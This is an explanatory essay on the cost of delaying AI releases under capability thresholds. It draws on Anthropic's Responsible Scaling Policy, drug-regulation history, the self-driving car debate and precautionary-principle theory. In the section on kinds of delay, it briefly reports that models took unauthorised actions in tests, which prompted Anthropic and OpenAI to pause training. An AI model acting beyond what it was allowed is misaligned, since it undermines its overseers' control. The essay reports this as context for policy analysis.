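# Risk-risk tradeoffs and the cost of delaying AI deployment under capability thresholds

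## What is a risk-risk tradeoff, and what does a capability threshold delay?

A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which reducing one risk creates or prolongs another. AI developers face such a choice when they finish a model that they judge too dangerous to release. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a rare skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of that class before offering them to the public.

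Withholding the model made it harder for criminals to use. It also left most of the world's programmers, scientists and security staff without it.

The vocabulary for such choices comes from health and environmental regulation. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, gathered case studies of American safety policies that lowered one danger and raised another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, likened the regulator to a physician whose treatments have side effects. The target risk is the danger a precaution is meant to reduce. A countervailing risk is one that the precaution creates, worsens or prolongs.

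If a regulator holds back a new heart drug for another year of trials, the target risk is a side effect that the early trials missed, and the countervailing risk is the heart attacks that patients continue to have in the meantime. The cost of delay is broader than the countervailing risk because it includes every benefit lost or postponed when the drug comes later than it could have, even benefits that have little to do with danger, such as a patient's earlier return to work.

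Countervailing risks are easy to overstate, and Wiener warns that some of his own examples are probably exaggerated. Workers who remove asbestos from buildings may get hurt, but the countervailing risk of the clean-up is only the extra danger of that job compared with the one they would otherwise have had. Similarly, someone waiting for a withheld AI model still has the previous one, so the delay deprives them only of the additional benefit the new model would have given them.

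Better design can also avoid some tradeoffs. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) cites government figures showing that passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by 1997. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults. A risk-superior option reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Wiener recounts that, for airbags, this option was to put children in the back seat and fit smarter airbags that adjust how they inflate.

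### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for catastrophic risks and responding to them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

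A developer names a threat and decides what a model would have to be able to do to make that threat serious. That level of ability is the capability threshold. The developer then tests its models, and when one reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or stops.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to use it. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported in September that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported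 the development of such weapons.

Anthropic's staff and outside parties run evaluations to help determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company explains the results and its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. It does not fix in advance which tests it will use to decide this.

The company uses several safeguards for models past this threshold. Classifiers, separate AI models that act as filters, screen what users type and the model's answers as it writes them. Trusted users can get exemptions. Testers look for wordings that slip past the filters, and security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The plans on Anthropic's policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) add a slower, closer analysis of finished answers and a procedure for repairing the filters after someone breaks them. To judge whether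 safeguards are enough, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither the product nor stolen weights will make lone users or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

A threshold of this sort delays a model's release only if the safeguards are ready later than the model. If both are ready together, the model comes out on time and only the uses that the safeguards block are unavailable.

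Anthropic has changed its promises about that gap. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks below acceptable levels. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It argues that if one developer stopped while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Coordinated Pausing* addresses the same problem with a scheme in which, once one developer finds a dangerous ability, the others also pause related work, and all resume only after reaching set safety thresholds.

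Developers also withhold models because of dangers their thresholds don't cover. The four rows of Anthropic's current table cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattack, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in an upcoming model, Astra, and responded with new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

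### What a developer can delay, and who bears the cost

The word "delay" covers decisions at several points in a model's life, and the people who pay for them differ.

A delay can come as early as training. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had stopped some training for several weeks and OpenAI for two after their models took unauthorised actions in tests (Fortune, 2026).

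Delaying training takes nothing away from present users. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models stayed available. The loss falls on future users of a model that does not yet exist, so estimating it means guessing what that model could have done. The loss may also be smaller than one would expect from the length of the delay. If the developer would have needed the same six weeks of safety work after training, doing it first may move the release date very little.

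A developer can instead finish a model but delay internal deployment, which means using it in the developer's own work. Lotz reported that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also list a review before internal deployment. The company's own researchers are held back first, and the public loses some of the benefit later, to the extent that the idle model would have brought the next one sooner. But slower progress is partly the aim, because the wait is a small first step towards a limit on AI systems building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

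Most people take "delay" to mean a delay in public release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The delay is often only partial, since both leading developers have released models to select partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the harm from the delay then falls on those who aren't partners. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is less likely to be a partner than a large technology firm.

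A developer may also offer a model as a service without releasing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Withholding the weights hardly affects ordinary users of the service, but it hinders researchers who want to study or alter the model's inner workings and organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company.

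The narrowest delay applies to particular uses. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, in June 2026, its filters redirected certain cybersecurity and biology queries to an older model, as described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Most users would seldom notice, but a biologist with innocent questions might be affected every day. Security teams can apply for fuller access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later model, so they lose only the time and effort of applying, unless the company turns them down.

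### Benefits postponed, benefits lost and dangers added

Arguments about the cost of delay often run together three different things.

A delay only postpones some benefits. A company that gets a better programming model in June instead of April works with the older one for two more months. If later models still arrive on their original dates, the company loses only those two months of improvement. If every later advance also slips by two months, the company stays two months behind for as long as progress continues.

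Other benefits never reach the people who needed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. He does not blame any precaution for that death, and he uses the story to explain his urgency in an essay that calls for slower AI development. Later patients got the full benefit of the cure, but the people who died before it arrived got none. An estimate of the harm from delay will miss them if it counts only how much later a benefit arrives.

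Waiting can also add danger. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools to prepare. Those who still lack these tools when the other models arrive will have more unrepaired flaws for attackers to exploit.

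This last harm counts as a risk. Even someone who gives no weight to faster science or higher incomes has to consider it, because in a bad enough case it could make withholding a model more dangerous than releasing it. It is also easy to count twice. An unrepaired flaw in a hospital's software is both a lost benefit of the model and a remaining danger, but it should be counted only once because the hospital suffers only one attack.

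These costs differ from the developer's lost revenue. Suppose a subscriber would have paid $20 a month for a withheld model worth $50 to her, and instead pays $20 to a competitor for a model worth $45. The first developer loses $20 in revenue, while she loses $5 in value. If the two models cost the same to run, society also loses $5, because the $20 has only moved to another firm. Lost revenue can also be smaller than society's loss. If scientists would have used the withheld model to find a treatment, the patients' loss could exceed anything the developer would have charged.

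A developer's accounts are therefore a poor guide to what users lose when a release is delayed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may be good evidence of the company's motives, but it does not measure what users went without. Investors' reactions are no better a measure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause.

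### Measuring the risk and judging the decision

How much a delay improves safety depends partly on what other developers have already released. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses after safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk that it adds to what other available models already pose. If a model that anyone can download gives an attacker nearly the same help, a new model may have a high absolute risk but a low marginal risk, and holding it back will prevent little harm. Anthropic's policy covers both measures. The company commits to analysing absolute risk for each threat, and to saying when it considers that risk significant even if its own models add little to the total.

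Because tests of a model's abilities are imperfect, any release rule will produce errors. A developer may withhold a safe model (a false alarm), which delays its benefits, or release a harmful one (a missed danger), which causes harm. For tests of a given accuracy, a lower threshold leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is and how often it happens.

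For most hazards, regulators can start with a rough rule and correct it as they learn. Wiener (2020) considers the case for precaution strongest for risks that could end civilisation, because nobody would have a chance to learn from the first mistake. But he adds that a precaution against one catastrophe can raise the odds of another, and that those who propose it must still assess that second risk.

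## Does caution have hidden victims?

Critics of precaution usually argue that it postpones the benefits of a new technology, and that some people die or suffer without them. They add that the officials responsible give these people too little weight because nobody can tell afterwards who they were. They conclude that a sound rule for releasing the technology must count these people.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator asks for one more year of trials. About 1,000 people die who would have lived. Their deaths are hard to tell apart from those of heart patients whom the drug could not have saved, and no death certificate mentions the extra trials. If the regulator had approved the drug and an unexpected side effect had killed 50 people, doctors could have traced those deaths to the drug, and the families could have testified before a legislature. An official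 who wants to avoid blame will ask for the extra year, although twenty times as many people die from the delay as would have died from the side effect.

The four claims show only that the 1,000 belong in the calculation. Whether the regulator should approve the drug at once, as those who use the argument often conclude, depends on how much harm delay and early approval would each cause. If the drug might injure a great many people, another year of trials could still be worth it.

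### From trial and error to a paralysing principle

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), distinguished two strategies for handling danger. Anticipation means predicting a hazard and preventing it. Resilience means letting people try new things, finding out what goes wrong and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience usually worked better, because small accidents teach people about hazards that nobody predicted. If a society forbids every trial until someone has proved it harmless, it never gains that knowledge. A sympathetic review, Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, acknowledges that when a less coercive policy saves lives, "we can never know how or whose".

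Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, where trial and error may teach its lesson too late.

Critics of regulation add another group of hidden victims, the people whom costly rules make poorer. Econlib, an online economics library, states in its entry on risk and safety that "a little richer is a lot safer." People in rich countries live longer than people in poor ones, so an expensive rule could cause deaths even if it kept no useful product off the market.

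Graham and Wiener compared the risk a rule creates (the countervailing risk) with the risk it is meant to reduce (the target risk). This made the argument easier to test, because an analyst could make the comparison without believing that resilience is better in general.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same kind of comparison to criticize the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. He accepts weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He objects to the strong version, which demands regulation whenever an activity might harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues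 that this version "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk.

One of Sunstein's examples is the Clinton administration's plan to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. According to one estimate he cites, every $7.25 million of regulatory spending causes one death by making people poorer, so the stricter limit might also cause almost 30 deaths a year. Another study's figure is $15 million, which would mean about 13 deaths. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close local water systems and leave people using private wells with even more arsenic. A rule against every plausible health risk would therefore forbid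 both the old limit and the new one.

Sunstein does not endorse either figure for lives lost through regulatory spending, and he notes that economists dispute whether the effect exists. His argument holds even if the figures are wrong, because under the strong precautionary principle a merely possible harm is enough to rule out any action, including regulation.

He also explains why many people still think the principle gives clear advice. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and they tend to see the injuries a new drug causes as losses but the cures that never arrive as missed gains. They also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and they often overlook a rule's side effects when thinking about the problem it was meant to solve. These biases support the claim that decision-makers undercount the victims of delay.

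### The drug lag

Drug regulation is the best-studied case, because a regulator can keep a drug off the market and researchers can count the drugs that reach patients.

Before 1962, American companies had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. That year Congress amended the law so that they also had to show that it worked. In a 1973 estimate of the amendment's effects, the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

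Peltzman then used the demand for new drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients, and compared this with what patients saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. According to a 1976 *Spotlight* on Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he found that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs less common. They had also weakened competition, which raised what consumers paid by $50 million a year. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented.

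The amendments may not have caused the whole decline. New chemical entities fell from 44 a year in 1959–1962 to 17 a year in the next four years, a more sudden drop than one would expect if chemists were simply running out of easy discoveries. But the thalidomide disaster, described below, happened at the same time and could have made companies and doctors warier of new drugs even without a new law.

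Economists tried to separate these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies drew on the same science but worked under different rules. Suppose new drugs per million spent on research had halved in Britain and fallen by three quarters in the United States. A cause common to both countries could explain a halving, but only a cause particular to the United States, such as the amendments, could explain the rest.

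Critics began to speak of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for medicines that doctors abroad already prescribed. By 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. American companies increasingly introduced new drugs abroad before trying to sell them at home.

These comparisons are good evidence that regulation delayed drugs, but weaker evidence of how many people the delay killed. If a drug sold only in Britain was a near copy of one already available in America, an American patient lost little by waiting for it.

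Peltzman's dollar figure also assumes that buyers' demand fairly measures what a drug is worth. Reason magazine, which admired the study, predicted that the FDA would attack this assumption instead of producing a rival calculation. The attack would have had some force, because Congress had required proof of effectiveness out of doubt that patients and doctors could judge a drug's worth unaided. Anyone who shares that doubt will not accept buyers' willingness to pay as the measure of their loss.

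Mulligan (2021) examined newer cases in *Peltzman Revisited* and largely agreed with Peltzman. After the United States made it easier to bring generic drugs to market in 2017, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. In Mulligan's model, easier entry discourages innovation, but consumers gain more from the competition than they lose. He also found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. A pandemic is an extreme case, however, because delaying a vaccine by a month does far more harm than delaying an ordinary drug.

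Mulligan notes that before the FDA approves a treatment, many patients use alternatives outside its jurisdiction, some of them unsafe or useless. A waiting patient may therefore be worse off than one who stays on the old medicine, a harm that simple comparisons leave out.

Thalidomide is the classic example of caution preventing harm. Doctors in Europe gave the sedative to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs. Almost none of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company that wanted to sell it in the United States for better evidence of safety. Nobody can identify the American children her delay protected or the patients who missed a cure because other drugs were delayed.

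The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 amendments almost at once. But Kelsey had held the drug back under the old law, which already required evidence of safety. Peltzman measured the cost of the caution that Congress added afterwards. Even if he was entirely right, his result is no argument against the earlier caution that kept thalidomide off the US market.

### Cars that are only slightly safer

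Peltzman studied the effects of an existing rule, while Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, simulated the effects of one that governments might adopt. They compared allowing self-driving cars onto the market once the cars were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares early and late deployment in two of its scenarios. In the early scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and take 40 years to account for 80 percent of the miles Americans travel. In the late scenario, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach the same share in 30 years because buyers trust them more. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the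 late ones 580,000, so waiting results in 520,000 more deaths.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in every one, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run. That result partly reflects their assumptions. RAND explains that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, rather than predicting either rate. The researchers reasoned that the cars improve mostly through being driven, so keeping them off the road also slows their improvement. Without that link, delay would lead to fewer additional deaths.

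Kalra did not think the numbers settled the matter. She warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and she thought the best moment for release was probably between "slightly better" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

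Since then, self-driving cars have spread much more slowly than in the early scenario, but they have been much safer than the cars at the scenario's start. Nobody could buy one in 2020. That year Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix and has since expanded city by city.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, compares these taxis with human drivers in four cities. From 2021 to 2024, the taxis covered about 50 million driverless miles, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same places. Per mile, the taxis were in 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and in 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent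 more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which of the crashes reported by the companies an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over that distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars had driven only on urban roads that the company had already mapped, so the record may not hold on snowy country roads.

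This experience supports the general point that waiting for perfection would have been a mistake, but it does not test RAND's early scenario, in which cars only 10 percent safer than people go on general sale. Waymo started with a small fleet in a few places, where it could learn from every mile and a software fault could hurt only a limited number of people. This is close to what Wildavsky recommended. Kalra's fear of a backlash came true for one of Waymo's competitors, Cruise, which lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business, while Waymo continued to operate.

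A lower average number of crashes may also hide a change in who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit by speeding robotaxis in school crossings. He doubts that the public would or should accept this as a plain success. Waymo's data show no sign of such a shift, since its cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It is harder to dismiss Koopman's warning that if robotaxis make travel cheaper, people will travel more, and total deaths could rise even though each mile is safer.

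Koopman thinks that once a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers on average, it should not be held back just in the hope of a better average. He also wants it to meet several other conditions, such as obeying traffic laws and not moving risk onto vulnerable people.

### How the argument reached AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer applied this way of thinking to digital technology under the name "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new things by default, and governments should deal with problems as they appear. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, "best-case scenarios will never come about". An interview about the idea, published by the Manhattan Institute, includes an exception for cases where someone can make a compelling case that an invention, such as a drug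 with dangerous side effects, will do serious harm.

Much then depends on what counts as a compelling case. Clinical trials can reveal a drug's side effects while only a few hundred people are taking it. If an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, the only evidence available before a disaster is indirect, such as tests of what the model knows and how well it can guide a novice. Someone who accepts such tests as compelling can support both permissionless innovation and capability thresholds.

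The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen allowed far fewer exceptions in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) recounts his belief that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and Fortune (2023) reported that he called deaths that AI could have averted, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

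Another article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The first question has since become harder to dismiss. Few people want to stop medical AI, but the most advanced models are general-purpose, so a developer that withholds one because it is good at finding software flaws also withholds it from doctors and biologists.

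The word "murder" adds nothing to the estimate of how many people die. Using it equates failing to help someone with killing them, which most legal systems and many moral theories reject. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept this, but would then also have to call a developer a murderer if its model helped cause a massacre, however good the developer's intentions.

Others have used the argument against specific legislation. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, cited Wildavsky against California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the safety of advanced AI models. The article objected that the bill seemed to depend on the idea that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

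In April 2026, Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier compared AI to self-driving cars in the Washington Examiner article *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They recalled that Congress failed in 2017 to pass two bills that would have created national rules for self-driving cars. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer wrote of an "invisible graveyard" and warned that the many AI bills before state legislatures could create another.

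They admit that opponents of self-driving cars are not to blame for all those deaths. The opponents' share is probably small. Suppose the bills had passed and self-driving cars had carried a tenth of all traffic from the start of 2018, far more than in RAND's early scenario. If the cars had been 10 percent safer than people, they would have prevented about 1 percent of the deaths, or some 2,800. If they had been 80 percent safer, they would have prevented about 22,000. Either number is large enough to matter, but readers can learn very little from the total of 278,000 about how many deaths the delay caused. It is also unclear how much the missing law held the cars back, since Waymo opened its service without it.

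Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. Their complaint is about legislatures, so it applies less strongly to a safety framework that a developer writes for itself. If several companies set their own thresholds and revise them as they learn, they are in effect developing safety rules by trial and error. This defense of the frameworks weakens as governments build laws on them, because companies then have less freedom to experiment.

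### Testing the claims

Precaution postpones benefits only when nothing else would have held them up for as long. A regulator that refuses to approve a finished drug keeps it from almost every patient, but an AI model is often several steps away from the patient. Suppose that delaying a new model by a month means it identifies a promising drug in April instead of March, but the hospital that will test the drug has no room for a trial before September. The delay does not harm patients, because the trial starts no later than it would have anyway. If the model instead advised doctors directly, a month's delay could matter a great deal. A later section considers how often each situation arises.

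Some delays almost certainly cause deaths. Even Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, begins his argument with his father's death shortly before a cure arrived. People disagree about how many deaths a given delay causes and what harm it prevents.

Caution has victims nobody can see, but it saves people who never know they were saved. Sunstein reports that defenders of precaution also argue from psychology that people tend to be too optimistic and to neglect dangers far in the future. He cites a 2002 collection of case studies, edited by Poul Harremoës and others, of governments that responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos and the drug DES. Officials in those cases undercounted the victims of delaying precautions.

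Whether a decision-maker undercounts the cost of waiting also depends on its incentives. An FDA official earns nothing when a good drug reaches patients and may lose a career over a bad one. An AI company earns money every month its model is on sale, so it has a reason to favor release, at least for benefits that customers pay for. But Andreessen's manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create. If so, a company that considered only its own revenue would overlook most of what its customers and everyone else lost from a delay. It would also overlook most of the harm its model did to strangers, unless a court made it pay.

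The remaining claim, that a sound rule must count the hidden victims, is hard to object to, and some defenders of precaution already accept it. In its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission asks officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. Sunstein finds this guidance largely sensible.

It is harder to agree on how to count these harms. One common method values a safety measure by what people would pay for it. Reviewing Sunstein's work in the Catholic magazine America, a critic objects that this method makes regulators value the lives of the wealthy ten times as highly as those of the poor. The choice of method would matter for AI because delaying a cheap medical adviser might do the most harm where people can pay least.

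The same review stresses consent. A dying patient can choose to take an untested drug and accept the danger, but the children injured by thalidomide had no such choice, and neither would the victims of an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Many people think a danger to bystanders needs a stronger justification than a danger to volunteers. On that view, a rule could count every victim of delay and still require the expected benefits of release to far exceed the expected harms.

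Anyone counting the hidden victims of precaution should also count its hidden beneficiaries. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, whose work Sunstein cites, argue that risk tradeoff analysis is biased when analysts look for a rule's accidental harms and ignore its accidental benefits. For example, an AI developer that spends two months protecting a model's weights against terrorists also protects them against ordinary thieves.

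### Precaution for catastrophes only

The best case for delaying an AI model relies on a difference between drug disasters and AI catastrophes. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it and sometimes their children. Doctors notice the harm, and the regulator can withdraw the drug. Peltzman could estimate the cost of a "typical" drug disaster because he had past disasters to work from. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and the harm from one might spread to people who never used the model and continue after its developer had switched it off.

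Sunstein writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention". On average, that risk would kill one person. If removing it required a delay that led to ten deaths, the delay would do more harm than good. But if there were the same small chance of 100 million deaths, the average loss would be 1,000 lives, and the delay would prevent far more deaths than it caused. When nobody knows the upper limit on the harm, the worst cases can account for most of the average loss even if they are very unlikely.

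Critics can fairly reply that this reasoning would rule out every release, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh any benefit. Defenders of precaution have therefore tried to specify which imagined disasters a developer should take seriously.

Sunstein himself proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks regulators may reasonably focus on avoiding the worst outcome when a danger is catastrophic and experts cannot assign it a probability. But they must still consider the precaution's downsides, including whether it could cause a catastrophe of its own.

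The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, if the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and if people care relatively little about any gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The outcomes must also be realistic.

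The hidden victims make the condition about gains in Gardiner's rule hard to satisfy. A patient with six months to live cares a great deal about a cure that might arrive in five months. The rule fits more easily where caution means losing only convenience or income, or where the danger is so great that even a later cure depends on avoiding it. In the latter case, a society that survives can still develop the cure for later patients, though not for those who die waiting.

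Daniel Steel offered a more direct answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel requires consistency: the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. For example, a rule that restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe could justify withholding a model that would help novices make a pandemic virus. The rule would also forbid withholding the model only if doing so had its own plausible route to catastrophe, and a few months of slower programming or research would not normally qualify. The rule can therefore guide decisions in many cases where Sunstein's strong version cannot.

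Steel also requires efficiency, which means that among the precautions that pass the consistency test, decision-makers should prefer the one with the fewest harmful side effects. If a filter on dangerous biology questions would reduce the danger as much as withholding the whole model, they should choose the filter. So even a developer that puts avoiding catastrophe first has to find out what harm each kind of delay would do.

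## Do developers' frameworks count the cost of not deploying?

Developers' frameworks only partly account for the benefits lost by not deploying a model. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and Microsoft's executives consider a similar question before they approve a high-risk model. Most other developers mention benefits when they explain why they have a framework, but base release decisions on risk. None of the leading developers' frameworks includes a method for estimating what people lose while they wait for a model.

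A developer can weigh a model's benefits against its risks without counting the cost of delay. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100 over its lifetime and cause an expected harm of 20. A developer that asks only whether the benefits justify the risk will release it, for a net benefit of 80. But suppose two more months of work on safeguards would cut the expected harm to 5, while the delay would reduce the benefits by 10. Waiting would then yield a net benefit of 85. The developer can discover this only by estimating how much the delay would reduce both the benefits and the expected harm.

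### Anthropic's early versions

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy, of September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, kept that structure. The company could release a model if its abilities were well below every threshold, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards were missing, the model's value made no difference.

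Anthropic had considered benefits earlier, when it chose the thresholds and safeguards. It wrote that in developing these standards it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development", but it gave no figures and did not describe the weighing. Its reasons for two of its choices give some idea of which benefits it considered. It wanted strong safeguards on models that could help novices make weapons, partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve equally. It set no threshold for cyberattack, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. In both cases the benefit it considered was protection against the same kind of harm, and it did not mention cures or higher incomes.

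A footnote in version 2.1 addressed the drawbacks of precautions more directly. If Anthropic could not immediately build the stronger safeguards a model needed, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on one subject to a weaker model. Among the measures that met the safety standard, it would choose those that changed customers' experience least. This is close to Steel's efficiency requirement for precautions.

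Anthropic did not expect to withhold whole models often, so it had little reason to work out what would be lost in a long delay. It wrote that stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, "should rarely be necessary" because temporary measures would be available.

### The change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It describes the policy as, among other things, Anthropic's way of making sure, from the point of view of the whole world, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". At least in principle, a large benefit could now justify a risk that the old test would have ruled out as unacceptable.

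Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, requires each Risk Report to include a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why. The policy does not prescribe a unit of measurement, a list of benefits to consider, or a required ratio of benefits to risks.

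Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and make the final decision on any plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but do not ordinarily need the consent of either.

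The timing of Risk Reports weakens the link between this determination and any particular release. The reports follow their own schedule and cover models that the public can already use. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it promises to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not a new account of its benefits. The company may well consider benefits before each release, but its policy only requires it to explain the weighing later, in the next Risk Report, where it may assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

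The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to explain a decision to hold a model back. The company has to explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, but not why the safety gained by waiting justifies what users lose. The August 2026 report disclosed an unnamed system, "Model 2", that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* but could only guess at the reason: the model might be too specialised for the public, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up. How much the public loses depends heavily on which reason is right. If the model is specialised for Anthropic's own research, for example, the public loses little without it.

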